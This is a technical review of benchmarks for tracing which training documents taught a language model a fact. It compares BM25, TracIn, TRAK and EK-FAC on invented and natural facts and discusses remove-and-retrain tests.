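LMEnt's corpus may be the easiest place to combine these parts. It has 10.5 million passages, so a TrackStar index would take about 2.5 terabytes. The largest LMEnt model has only 1 billion parameters. If relation labels were added, researchers could use every method to rank the entire training text and then a pool of 300 distractors, with the same models and facts. That would isolate the effect of pool size, which the comparison between FTRACE and the 19.6 million T-REx sentences can't do.

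## How are invented facts used to make the source certain?

A model that knows a real fact may have learned it from a passage outside the answer key. Invented facts remove most of that doubt. If a researcher makes up a fact, trains a model on examples that state it and finds that the model then knows it, the model must have learned it from those examples, because the fact exists nowhere else.

The argument only works under certain conditions:

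- **Before training**, the model must do no better than chance on the fact. With thousands of possible answers, that means an accuracy of about zero.
- **After training**, it must answer correctly, because a wrong answer may have no source at all.
- **Other facts** must not allow the model to work out the answer.

Even with invented facts, the source is certain only for the examples as a group. If fifty documents state a fact, the experiment shows that the model learned it from those fifty, but not how much each one contributed.

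### FTRACE-Synth and its numbered entities

Akyürek and colleagues built FTRACE-Synth around 5,000 entities identified only by number. Each entity has four written forms. For example, the fourth appears as "4-entity", "entity-4", "IV-entity" or "entity-IV". A program linked the entities at random using 37 relations from T-REx, each worded in two ways.

One invented fact is that entity 2686 received entity 4653 as an award. A training example might include "entity-2686 was awarded the entity-MMMMDCLIII" or "4653-entity given to MMDCLXXXVI-entity". With four forms for each name and two wordings, there are 32 ways to state the fact. Each example combines two facts and masks one entity in each fact. The full set has 50,000 facts and 3.19 million masked examples, and its 10,000 queries cover 5,000 facts.

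The conditions hold well here. mT5 answered none of the queries correctly before fine-tuning and 81% afterwards, accepting any of an entity's four forms. Because the links are random, knowing one fact about an entity doesn't help the model guess another.

These are the results, in percent, for facts that the model learned:

| Method | MRR | Precision@10 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 36.5 | 30.4 | 2.5 |
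| BM25 | 87.7 | 52.0 | 4.2 |
| Embeddings | 99.6 | 97.1 | 7.8 |
| TracIn | 100.0 | 99.5 | 8.0 |

Recall is low even for TracIn because, as calculated earlier, each query has about 124 labelled proponents instead of the 62 that the paper gives. The dataset's size supports the higher figure, since 3.19 million examples with two facts each, spread over 50,000 facts, come to about 128 examples per fact. Counting one fact per example would give about 64, so the published average may have left out the second fact.

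TracIn's perfect MRR is less impressive than it looks. With 124 proponents and at most 300 distractors in each candidate pool, even a random ordering would have a precision of about 29% and an MRR of about 0.5.

BM25 is at a disadvantage on this dataset because Akyürek and colleagues split the text only at spaces, which makes "entity-2686", "2686-entity" and the two Roman forms four unrelated words. If the program picks the forms independently, only about 8 of the 124 correct examples use the same forms as the query for both names. That would explain why BM25 usually ranks one correct example near the top, but only half of its top ten are correct.

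The formatting may make this worse. In the paper's printed examples, no space separates the two facts, so "3692-entity,entity-2686" becomes one word that matches neither name. mT5 breaks rare words into smaller pieces, and "entity-2686" and "2686-entity" probably share most of these pieces. So some of the advantage of the model-based methods may come from how the software splits words.

### CATT's functions and routing rules

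Yu and colleagues designed their Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) in 2026 to show which properties of the training text make tracing hard. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, on many small corpora that differ in how many facts they contain, how many documents they have per fact and whether they include distractors.

In the first task, Function Bindings, each fact gives the one value that an invented function returns for any input. For example, f2 always returns v2. Each function and value is a new token with a random starting vector, so the model has no earlier training on it and gets no information from the number in its name.

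A language model wrote the documents in seven genres, including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. No document contains the phrase "the output of" or shows an input between 1 and 100. The queries use both the phrase and inputs in that range, as in "The output of f2(67) is", so the tested model can't answer by repeating a memorized sentence. It answered 89% of these queries correctly with one document per fact, and all of them with five or more.

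The second task, Rule Routings, teaches rules for sorting objects. One rule sends suitcases with a red strap to the Birch queue and all others to the Cedar queue. Each document gives eight worked cases and states the rule. The query then describes a "valise", a word that no training document uses, and gives it a combination of properties that no document shows. To answer, the model must also know from pretraining that a valise is a kind of luggage, so the documents are necessary for the answer but aren't its only source.

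Accuracy alone is a poor check because there are only two possible answers. The original model scored 50% by nearly always choosing the queue named first. Yu and colleagues therefore also changed one property at a time and measured how much more often the answer changed when that property decided the answer than when it was irrelevant. The difference was 39 percentage points with three documents per rule and 90 with fifty. A low tracing score with few documents may occur because the model hadn't properly learned the rule, but that explanation is much less plausible with fifty.

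The training lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 49.5% to between 20% and 34% in the three fine-tuned models tested. This drop is one reason to ask whether invented facts resemble natural ones.

### What happens with more documents per fact

CATT ranks its whole training corpus, which has at most 5,000 documents in the main experiments. These are the recall scores for 50 function facts without distractors, with the cutoff set to the number of correct documents.

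| Method | 1 document per fact | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRAK, gradients compressed to 4,000 numbers | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, gradients compressed to 126,976 numbers | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Dot product | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The main results use the first version of TRAK, whose recall falls from about 0.9 to below 0.1. Compression causes much of that fall, since the version that keeps more of the gradient still finds half of the documents.

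The corpus also grows along the top row of the table, from 50 to 2,500 documents. Because the training budget stays at about 1,000 steps, the model trains on each document 200 times in the smallest corpus but only four times in the largest. Two of the other corpora can be compared without these differences, since both have 250 documents and the model trains on each one 40 times. TRAK's recall is 0.53 with 50 facts and five documents per fact, but 0.32 with 25 facts and ten documents per fact. Repeating a fact in more documents therefore seems to make TRAK's task harder.

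Yu and colleagues conclude that the number of facts matters much less. This is true of most methods, but not EK-FAC. With ten documents per fact, its recall fell from 0.67 to 0.22 when the number of facts rose from 50 to 100.

### Distractors that copy the query

For each document about f2, the version with distractors adds a line such as "The output of g2(41) is v2". This line copies the query's wording and ends in the right answer but is about another function. With these lines in the corpus, TRAK's recall dropped to about zero at every number of documents per fact. EK-FAC's average fell from 0.59 to 0.06, while BM25 stayed between 0.89 and 1.00.

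The models trained without distractors answered more accurately at every number of documents per fact, so the answers don't depend on the distractors, even if training on them makes "v2" more likely after those words. The gradient methods' ranking of distractors above the documents that teach the fact is therefore a mistake, even for methods that look for causes.

BM25 makes few errors because it gives rare words more weight. In a corpus with 50 facts and one distractor per document, the name "f2" occurs in one text out of 100, which gives it a weight of about 4.6. The word "output" occurs in at least half of the texts, so its weight is at most 0.7. The errors BM25 does make may come from the input numbers. The number 67 never appears as an input in a document that teaches a fact, but it appears in some distractors, and BM25 gives it a high weight because it is rare.

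### Why the usual loss hides the fact

Yu and colleagues traced the gradient methods' failures partly to the usual loss, called cross-entropy. Compared with the negative log-odds, its gradient has the extra factor $(1-p)$ mentioned earlier, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. The factor comes from the way a language model turns a raw score $z_j$ for every token $j$ into probabilities. If $y$ is the correct token, the two losses are

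$$-\log p=-z_y+\log\sum_{j}e^{z_j},\qquad -\log\frac{p}{1-p}=-z_y+\log\sum_{j\neq y}e^{z_j}$$

The only difference is that the second sum leaves out the correct token. Differentiating with respect to the raw scores gives:

| | Correct token | Any other token $j$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $-(1-p)$ | $p_j$ |
| Negative log-odds | $-1$ | $p_j/(1-p)$ |

Multiplying the second row by $(1-p)$ gives the first. The parameters affect the loss only through the raw scores, so the same relation holds for the full gradient.

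Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.98 and two others 0.015 and 0.005. The cross-entropy gradient with respect to the three raw scores is (−0.02, 0.015, 0.005), and the log-odds gradient is (−1, 0.75, 0.25). The two point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient is one-fiftieth as long.

After fine-tuning, the model predicts "v2" with near certainty where a document gives f2's return value. With cross-entropy, that token therefore adds almost nothing to the document's score, while an unpredictable adjective elsewhere in the document keeps its full effect. The words that state a fact count less as the model learns it better.

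The second change is to score a document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of all its tokens. These are the recall scores for plain dot products on one model, with distractors and 50 documents per fact:

| | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Yu and colleagues describe the problem as dilution, in which irrelevant tokens drown out the few that matter. With distractors, length is also a large part of the problem. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a document that teaches a fact has about 240, so averaging over all tokens divides the document's evidence by a number twenty times larger than the one used for the distractor. Across the different numbers of documents per fact, dot products with the log-odds loss have a mean recall of 0.05 when averaged over all tokens and 0.85 when summed. Using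 the top ten tokens raises this to 0.99.

The next table shows each method's average recall with its standard score and with both changes. The version of TracIn used here compresses each layer's gradients separately.

| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Routing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
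| TracIn | 0.14 → 1.00 | 0.04 → 0.99 | 0.06 → 0.32 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |
| BM25 (unchanged) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Across all settings, the two changes together raised recall by 35 percentage points for TrackStar, 72 for dot products, and amounts in between for four other methods. These figures exclude the standard version of TRAK, which has no scores for individual tokens. When Yu and colleagues switched it fully to the log-odds loss, its recall on functions without distractors rose only from 0.36 to 0.37.

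The routing rules remain difficult. With the new loss, the tokens that name the queue tend to score highest. But every document in the corpus names both queues many times, so these tokens probably do little to distinguish the rules. This is an extreme version of the "country: USA" problem, because the whole corpus shares only two answers.

The best number of tokens to keep also differs between tasks, and a real corpus has no ground truth for choosing it. Keeping only the top tokens made little difference on the real facts in FTRACE-TREx.

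### FakeWiki's invented articles

Numbered entities and artificial functions look nothing like ordinary text. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, used invented encyclopedia articles instead. Their benchmark, FakeWiki, has 3,537 articles about people, places, organizations and ideas that don't exist. Three language models wrote the articles, each at most 500 words long. Software then removed near-duplicates, and a language model discarded titles it judged to be real.

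Each article comes with five questions whose answers have at most five words. There are also three kinds of rewritten article:

| Version | What it contains | Counts as a correct source? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The same facts in different words | Yes |
| Retro-generated article | The answers, hidden in an article on an unrelated topic | Yes |
| Anti-document | Nearly the same text, with the answers changed or deleted | No |

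Li and colleagues continued pretraining nine open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on this text for three passes. The training did not include the questions. A tracing method then ranked the documents using a model's answer and, in some cases, the question. The method succeeded if any correct version was in its top ten.

On plain questions, the best of eleven text-search methods for each model succeeded 55.7% of the time on average. SteerFuse, which combines text search with a signal from the model's internal activations, reached 69.2%. ScoringModel, a small network trained to match answers with their source articles, reached 77.2%.

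Li and colleagues tested neither BM25 nor any gradient method. Their only word-matching method, MinHash, scored 0.5% or less on every model, but it is a poor substitute for BM25. MinHash estimates what share of the short word sequences in two texts appear in both, so the difference in length alone keeps the estimate low. Even counting single words, a question and answer with 20 distinct words could overlap with an article of 250 distinct words by at most 8%. BM25 has no such limit because it adds up the words that match.

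The names in the questions still seem to help a lot. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, one text-embedding method found a correct source 7.3% of the time when it searched with the answer alone and 70.9% of the time when it also had the question, which usually names the subject. Adding the question helped this method on all nine models. ScoringModel also did best on plain questions when it used only text embeddings, without the model's internal states. In that form it would return the same list for any model that gave the same answer, as BM25 would. Li and colleagues caution that a high rank doesn't show that a document caused the answer.

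FakeWiki also makes the source less certain than the other two benchmarks do. The paper doesn't report how often the models answered correctly before or after training, so some answers may be guesses that no article taught. The training text also appears to include the anti-documents. If an article says a society began in 1911 and its anti-document says 1923, a model that answers "1923" probably learned that from the anti-document, but the answer key never counts an anti-document as correct.

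The retro-generated articles have the opposite problem, since one could count as a correct source without stating the fact. The instructions for writing them are to hide each answer once and not to mention the question, so an article on architecture could contain the year 1911 without mentioning the society.

The main score is also a weak test of whether a method can tell an article from its anti-document, because a method still gets full credit if it ranks the anti-document first and the article second. A stricter score that counts only first place lowers ScoringModel's result on Qwen3-8B from 78.1% to 59.5% and that of the best text-search method from 43.1% to 12.5%. Anti-documents may often rank first in the text search, but the paper doesn't report how often.

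### Why BM25 wins on CATT and loses on FTRACE-Synth

The three benchmarks satisfy the conditions to different degrees:

| | FTRACE-Synth | CATT, functions | FakeWiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the model know the facts beforehand? | No, it scored 0% | No, the tokens are new | Unlikely, but not tested |
| Accuracy after training | 81% | 89–100%, or 78–99% with distractors | Not reported |
| Forms of each name | Four | One | Not controlled |
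| Texts ranked per query | A few hundred | The whole corpus | The whole corpus |
| BM25 | Below TracIn | Above all standard gradient scores | Not tested |

BM25's results most likely differ because of how the names are written. In CATT, each function has exactly one name, which occurs in the query and in every document about that function. BM25 can match on that name even though the genre, wording and example inputs vary. The routing queries change the noun but keep the rare words for the object's properties, which is enough for BM25 to get a perfect score there too. In FTRACE-Synth, most correct examples have at least one of the names in a different form from the one in the query.

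DATE-LM, Jiao and colleagues' benchmark, fits the same pattern, since BM25 lost its lead on recall there and the labelled examples seem to share little with the query beyond the substituted answer. In all these tests, BM25 does better when the correct passages repeat the query's rare words, and whether the facts are invented makes little difference.

The names can't explain everything, because the gradient methods also changed. On FTRACE-Synth, TracIn succeeded after Akyürek and colleagues had chosen its best layers, and it ranked only a few hundred examples. On CATT, TracIn first used the standard loss and ranked every document. With the new loss and the top ten tokens, it matched BM25 on functions and slightly beat BM25 when there were distractors. BM25's clear win on CATT therefore came partly from how the gradient methods computed their scores.

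Two small experiments would separate these explanations. One would give BM25 a list of each entity's four forms in FTRACE-Synth, so that it counts them as the same word. The other would give each CATT function four names and change nothing else. If the names are the main cause, BM25 should improve sharply in the first experiment and get much worse in the second.

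## Do invented facts behave like facts learned in pretraining?

Invented facts behave only partly like facts learned in pretraining. A model learns both kinds gradually, gaining a little from each text that states the fact, and it tends to forget both when such texts stop appearing. But benchmarks usually teach invented facts about subjects new to the model, in a short burst after pretraining, with little other text alongside them. These choices affect which tracing methods score well.

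### Late and all at once

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed record of facts entering a model during pretraining. Its team, which is different from TrackStar's, had GPT-4 write passages about fictional subjects, such as the "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars. They resumed pretraining OLMo from saved checkpoints, with its original data and settings, and replaced part of a batch with these passages every 100 steps. Some passages appeared ten times in the same words, some ten times in different words, and some only once. Pretraining then continued as normal.

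To follow what the model learned, Chang, Park and colleagues tracked the log probability $\ell$ of the answer in three kinds of test sentence. One kind copied a sentence from the passage, another reworded it, and a third required combining several statements. The log probability rose right after each insertion, most for copied sentences and least for combined statements, and then began to fall. They measured how much of the gain remained $t$ steps after the last peak:

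$$R(t)=\frac{\ell_{\text{peak}+t}-\ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}}-\ell_{\text{before}}}$$

If $\ell$ was −8 before the first insertion, −4 at the peak and −7 some time later, a quarter of the gain remained. $R$ fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of $t$, so the model lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. The slope of this line gives the speed of forgetting. These are the slopes for the 7-billion-parameter model, with identical passages before the slash and paraphrases after it:

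| Pretraining so far | Copied sentence | Reworded sentence | Combined statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 billion tokens | 0.26 / 0.20 | 0.24 / 0.20 | 0.18 / 0.14 |
| 500 billion tokens | 0.25 / 0.21 | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.20 / 0.15 |
| 1.5 trillion tokens | 0.20 / 0.18 | 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.16 / 0.19 |

Identical passages raised the probability more than paraphrases did at first, even for reworded sentences, but the model usually forgot the identical passages faster. By step 2,000 the two groups were about equal. At the latest checkpoint, paraphrases had no advantage on reworded sentences and did worse on combined statements.

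In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) later pretrained pairs of models from scratch that differ only in whether the researchers added text, including templated biographies of invented people, to the training data. In six further runs, they inserted the text only during part of training. When it appeared only in the first quarter, the final model had not memorized it. When it appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when the same text was spread over the whole run.

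The time of exposure therefore matters a great deal, but many tracing methods can't account for it. Suppose two identical documents state a fact, and the model sees one early in pretraining and the other near the end. BM25, embeddings and any gradient method that uses only the final model will score them equally, although the later one probably contributed much more to what the model still knows. Experiments that teach invented facts in a short fine-tuning run don't reveal this weakness, because the model sees all the documents at nearly the same time.

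TracIn uses earlier checkpoints, but it can overrate a document whose effect the model later forgets. If the loss on a query falls by 2.0 when the model trains on a document and then rises by 1.9 over the rest of pretraining, TracIn still credits the document with the full 2.0. The idealized version offsets this with negative credit for later examples, but that credit could be spread over millions of unrelated texts, so the document would still rank high. In a short fine-tuning run, the gain has less time to disappear.

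Fine-tuning also tends to use smaller batches. When Chang, Park and colleagues cut the batch size from 2,048 to 128, each insertion raised the probability more, but the model forgot faster. They suggest that a model never learns a fact if the gap between the fact's appearances is too long, and they estimate that this limit was dozens of times shorter with the smaller batches. A fine-tuning run stays within the limit by repeating its few documents many times.

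Models can also learn natural facts late in pretraining. Gottesman and colleagues found that their LMEnt models learned and forgot facts throughout pretraining, and learned the largest share in the final 20,000 steps. The models forgot some facts with more than 1,000 mentions and learned some with ten or fewer. An invented fact is therefore unusual because all the evidence for it appears late, not simply because the model learns it late.

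### How many wordings the model sees

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave an early demonstration that a model can memorize a text without being able to use the facts in it. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned them on questions about half of these people, and tested them on the other half:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
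|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings in a fixed order | 41% |
| One wording in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Results from a classifier that read the model's internal state explain the difference. With one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only 2% of the time until the text reached the words just before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the preceding details, such as the date of birth and university, rather than from the person's name. With five shuffled wordings of each biography, the classifier identified the employer almost perfectly as soon as the person's name appeared.

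This matters for gradient methods because a query usually contains only the name. If the model predicts an employer from the date of birth and the university, training on the biography mainly strengthens those links, and the document's gradient may bear little resemblance to the query's. BM25 can still match the document to the query as long as the document contains the name and the answer. Testing only facts that the model can recall, as most benchmarks do, removes the worst of these cases.

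But varied wording isn't always necessary. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions into pretraining instead of training on them afterward, the model reached 86.6% accuracy with only one biography per person.

More realistic experiments have since supported the main finding. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent events, write a structured fact sheet for each, and turn the sheets into news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other documents. They then continued training pretrained base models on web text with 5% fiction mixed in. The models learned least from the fact sheets, even though they had memorized most of them, and learned most from the varied documents. In the *Hubble* experiments, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrased biographies also did better than the one trained on exact copies when the question gave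 only a name, at least for biographies repeated many times.

A model may learn a fact in an unusual way if the benchmark states it in only one or two wordings. This criticism applies mainly to templated sets such as FTRACE-Synth, since CATT and FakeWiki use more varied documents.

### Subjects without a history

Most new facts a model is trained on concern subjects that already appeared in its training data. Partly for this reason, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) decided against using invented facts in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They argue that an experiment in which both the subject and the answer are fake covers only a small part of what learning a new fact usually involves. If a real subject is paired with a fake answer, such as London for Barack Obama's birthplace, the model may have to overwrite a fact instead of learning a new one. The swapped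 answers in DATE-LM have this second problem.

Gekhman and colleagues instead searched for real facts that PaLM 2-S, a Google model, hadn't learned. They counted a fact as unknown only if the model failed all 170 attempts to answer a question about it. They then fine-tuned the model on a mixture of known and unknown facts. Accuracy on separate questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had fitted most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Fitting them all took up to 50 passes, and by then the model had become worse at questions it could answer before. When it was trained on unknown facts alone, test accuracy fell from a peak of 37.5% to 25.8% by the end of training.

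Their sampling also gives a reason to doubt filters for "newly learned" facts. For about a third of the questions that the model never got right with its first choice, at least one random sample gave the correct answer. FTRACE-TREx's top-three filter probably misses some of these cases. Using invented facts largely avoids this problem.

Later studies reinterpreted the damage to old facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) rebuilt Gekhman and colleagues' experiment and treated the new errors as forgetting. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found that small models lost much of what they had learned about old individuals within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning on new ones, before learning much about the new ones. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) showed that much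 of this loss can be temporary, and that it depends on the kind of new fact.

Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B either on invented people with randomly chosen employers, cities and languages, or on real products whose manufacturers the model didn't know. In both cases, the model's recall of old facts collapsed. It recovered as the model learned about the invented people, but kept declining with the real products. They attribute the difference to the fact that a random name gives no clue to the person's employer, whereas the type of product gives a clue to the manufacturer, since a car probably comes from a carmaker. On their account, the product facts therefore all keep pushing the model in a common direction. Removing the strongest direction from each weight update brought back most of the lost facts. They caution that they tested only one model and that the two sets of facts differ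 in other ways too.

This is direct evidence that a model can learn invented and real facts differently. The small mathematical model in the same paper also suggests why invented facts might be easier to trace. It represents the subject and relation of fact $i$ by a vector called a key:

$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

Here $\mu$ is a direction that all facts share, $e_i$ is specific to fact $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the facts have in common. In the layer that reads the keys, the dot product of two facts' gradients is $(k_i\cdot k_j)(\delta_i\cdot\delta_j)$, where $\delta$ is the error signal for each fact. A fact's key has a dot product of 1 with itself and about $\alpha$ with another fact's key. Suppose we compare the right document with one about another subject, and $\delta_i\cdot\delta_j$ is the same for both. The right document then scores ten times as high when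 $\alpha$ is 0.1, but only 1.7 times as high when $\alpha$ is 0.6. Palit and colleagues did not test tracing. However, real subjects of the same type probably have more in common than random names do. If so, the signal for gradient methods, and probably for embedding methods too, is unusually clear with invented facts.

Newly created tokens, such as CATT's function names, help gradient methods because they resemble no other name that these methods could confuse them with. They help BM25 just as much, whereas FTRACE-Synth's use of several forms for each name hurts BM25.

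### What other documents contribute

During pretraining, documents about one person can help a model recall facts about another. Allen-Zhu and Li gave some of their invented people many varied biographies and the rest only one each. Training on the varied biographies of these "celebrities" considerably raised the model's accuracy on the others. The usual fact-tracing labels would not count the celebrity biographies as correct sources for those answers, even though they helped the model produce them.

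Zucchet and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Their models first learned which answers were common, then made almost no progress for a long time, and only then learned facts about individuals. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. During the plateau, the models developed attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the position where the model must produce the answer. The plateau disappeared when a new model started with attention patterns from a trained one. It was also shorter when some people appeared in the data more often than others.

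A model that has finished pretraining already has this machinery, so documents that state an invented fact probably account for most of what it still has to learn. A natural fact may also depend on early text about other people. Labels based on whether a document states the fact therefore match the causes better for invented facts than for natural ones, and on natural facts they put gradient methods at a greater disadvantage to text search. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that influential examples for a fact may work through general expectations about the relation or the entity.

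### Adapters and competing text

Yu and colleagues trained the CATT models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Whatever a model learned in this training must be in those matrices, so a gradient method can examine only them, which should reduce both computation and noise. Pretraining changes all the weights, so the change relevant to a natural fact could be anywhere in the network. BM25 is unaffected because it doesn't use the model's weights. Since every CATT model was trained with LoRA, the benchmark can't show how much this helps gradient methods.

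The amount of other text also differs greatly. Without distractors, one in 50 documents in CATT's main corpora is about any given function. In the OLMo experiment, a repeated passage took up about one in 200,000 training sequences during the insertions. Less competing text gives every method fewer chances to rank a wrong document first, and it changes what the model learns. With the same inserted text, the *Hubble* models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less of it than those trained on 100 billion. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that when fiction made up 50% or 100% of each batch, the models appeared only to memorize the wording, without a period of learning to generalize.

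This kind of concentrated training can also make gradient methods look worse than they are, because it leads to saturation. Rare facts in a large corpus are less likely to saturate, so the log-odds loss may help less with them.

### The case for injection and the case against

The main argument for injecting invented facts is that ordinary corpora don't come with a list of the facts they contain. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) gives this reason for using invented biographies, since researchers could not otherwise be sure that a new training set contains none of the old facts. A strong model may also learn nothing new from real facts, which leaves nothing to trace. Jiao and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture of true and false facts did not improve its accuracy on true ones, presumably because it already knew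 them.

Injection also allows randomized experiments. In the *Hubble* models, Wei and colleagues randomly chose whether each text would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with the texts that never appeared serving as a control group. In natural data, a sentence that occurs often may also be simpler or concern a more famous subject, so it is hard to tell whether repetition, simplicity or fame made the model remember it.

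But even when a fact is invented, a correct answer may draw on documents that never mention it. For a third of their invented events, Kirchenbauer and colleagues kept every related document out of training. The model still improved on multiple-choice questions about those events, almost as much as on questions about the events it had trained on. Training on web text alone produced no such gain. The model may have learned what kind of answer the fiction tends to contain, or the invented events may have overlapped. A benchmark can test for this indirect learning by withholding some facts entirely and checking whether accuracy on them rises.

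The more serious objection is that a method may do well on the clean signals from injected facts and fail on the diffuse signals from natural ones. For example, scoring only the top tokens helped greatly on CATT's functions but made little difference on FTRACE-TREx. Success on injected facts is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on natural ones. Failure is stronger evidence that it won't, because injected facts should be easier to trace, but only if the failure wasn't caused by saturation or another effect of the injection.

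### A test that would settle the matter

A fair comparison needs natural and invented facts in the same model, with the same frequency, wording and time of exposure. One way to get this is to replace real facts instead of adding new ones. Researchers could take 3,000 facts about obscure subjects from an open pretraining corpus, identify the passages that state them, and assign each fact at random to one of three groups:

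| Group | Change to the corpus |
|---|---|
| Natural | None |
| Invented, without a history | Replace the subject's name and the answer in the passages that state the fact, and remove the subject's other mentions |
| Invented, with a history | Replace the name everywhere, and the answer wherever a passage states the fact |

Researchers would then train one model from scratch on the edited corpus. Because every replacement stays in its original position, the groups would have the same frequency, wording and timing on average. The new names should look ordinary and break into about as many tokens as the old ones. Random assignment also keeps a real passage and its invented copy out of the same corpus, where each would act as a distractor for the other.

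LMEnt's annotated Wikipedia corpus would make the replacements easier, because Gottesman and colleagues have already marked mentions that use other names or descriptions. Since the existing LMEnt models know few facts, the researchers would have to either train a larger model or choose facts with enough mentions to be learned. They would also need to pool and judge each method's top results to make up for missing labels.

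Each method would rank the whole corpus for every fact that the model can recall. With 1,000 such facts per group and a typical standard deviation of about 0.45 in reciprocal rank, a difference of 0.04 in MRR would be about two standard errors. If the order of the methods and the gaps in their scores were similar in all three groups, invented facts would be a reasonable substitute for natural ones in benchmarks. If gradient methods did better only in the group without a history, the missing associations would be the cause. If the results agreed across all three groups but differed from those on a fine-tuned benchmark, the cause would more likely be the late burst, the adapter or the lack of competing text, and further runs could change these one at a time.

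## What happens to a fact when its labelled sentences are removed from training?

If a model learned a fact from the benchmark's labelled sentences, retraining it without them should leave it unable to answer questions about that fact. In a remove-and-retrain test, researchers delete a set of training examples, repeat the training from the same starting point, and count how many of the queried facts the model no longer gets right. On FTRACE-TREx, the model still answers most of the questions correctly after retraining without any of the labelled sentences.

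### The 2023 test

Park and colleagues ran the first test of this kind on FTRACE-TREx in *TRAK*. They chose 50 facts that mT5-small answered incorrectly before fine-tuning and correctly afterwards, and made three reduced training sets. They fine-tuned the pretrained model on each set and averaged the results over eight models.

| Examples deleted | Number | Accuracy lost on the 50 facts |
|---|---|---|
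| The 500 that TRAK ranked highest for each fact | 17,914 | 34% |
| The 500 that BM25 ranked highest for each fact | 18,146 | 10% |
| All labelled proponents | 10,780 | 12% |

(TRAK's and BM25's totals are below 25,000 because some examples rank highly for several facts.)

Each deletion removed only about 1% of the training set. Deleting the examples TRAK selected did nearly three times as much damage as deleting the labelled proponents, even though deleting the proponents leaves no labelled statement of any of the 50 facts. Park and colleagues therefore call TRAK's low retrieval score an artifact of the benchmark.

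The baseline is a weak point. Each loss is measured against an accuracy of 100%, which the original model reaches only because the test uses facts it got right. Two training runs on the same data with different random seeds don't learn exactly the same facts. When Yu and colleagues repeated the test in October 2026, models retrained on the complete training set got only 86% of their 50 facts right on average. If the same was true in 2023, the change of seed accounts for about 14 points of each loss. That is more than the entire loss for BM25 or the labels, but removing the sentences TRAK chose would still have lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

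### The 2026 repetition

Yu and colleagues measured each loss against a model retrained with the same seed and nothing deleted. They deleted the same number of examples for every method, taking each fact's next-ranked example in turn. The largest deletion was 11,522 examples, the number of labelled proponents for their 50 facts. They retrained with eight seeds for most methods, but for BM25 and the labels they used three at the largest size and one or two at the smaller sizes.

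In the table, losses are in percentage points, and the last two columns are for the largest deletion. Rows marked "new loss" use the negative log-odds that the same team used on CATT. For dot products and EK-FAC, these rows also use only the ten highest-scoring tokens.

| Chosen by | 2,000 deleted | 5,000 deleted | 11,522 deleted | Share of labelled proponents deleted | Loss on other facts of the same relations |
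|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 4 | 4 | 9 | 100% | 1.1 |
| BM25 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 76% | 2.4 |
| Dot product, as published | 3 | 7 | 7 | 8% | 3.1 |
| Dot product, new loss | 11 | 16 | 23 | 18% | 7.7 |
| TRAK, as published | 9 | 10 | 8 | 13% | 4.2 |
| TRAK, new loss | 13 | 28 | 40 | 24% | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, as published | 13 | 25 | 30 | 17% | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, new loss | 20 | 32 | 46 | 28% | 13.9 |

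After every labelled proponent was removed, the model still answered about 77% of the questions, or 38 or 39 of the 50. Deleting 2,000 sentences chosen by EK-FAC with the new loss lowered accuracy more than deleting 11,522 chosen by the labels. At the largest deletion size, the standard errors are 3 points for the labels and 5 for BM25, so the two may not differ, but both fall well short of the 40- and 46-point drops produced by the best gradient scores.

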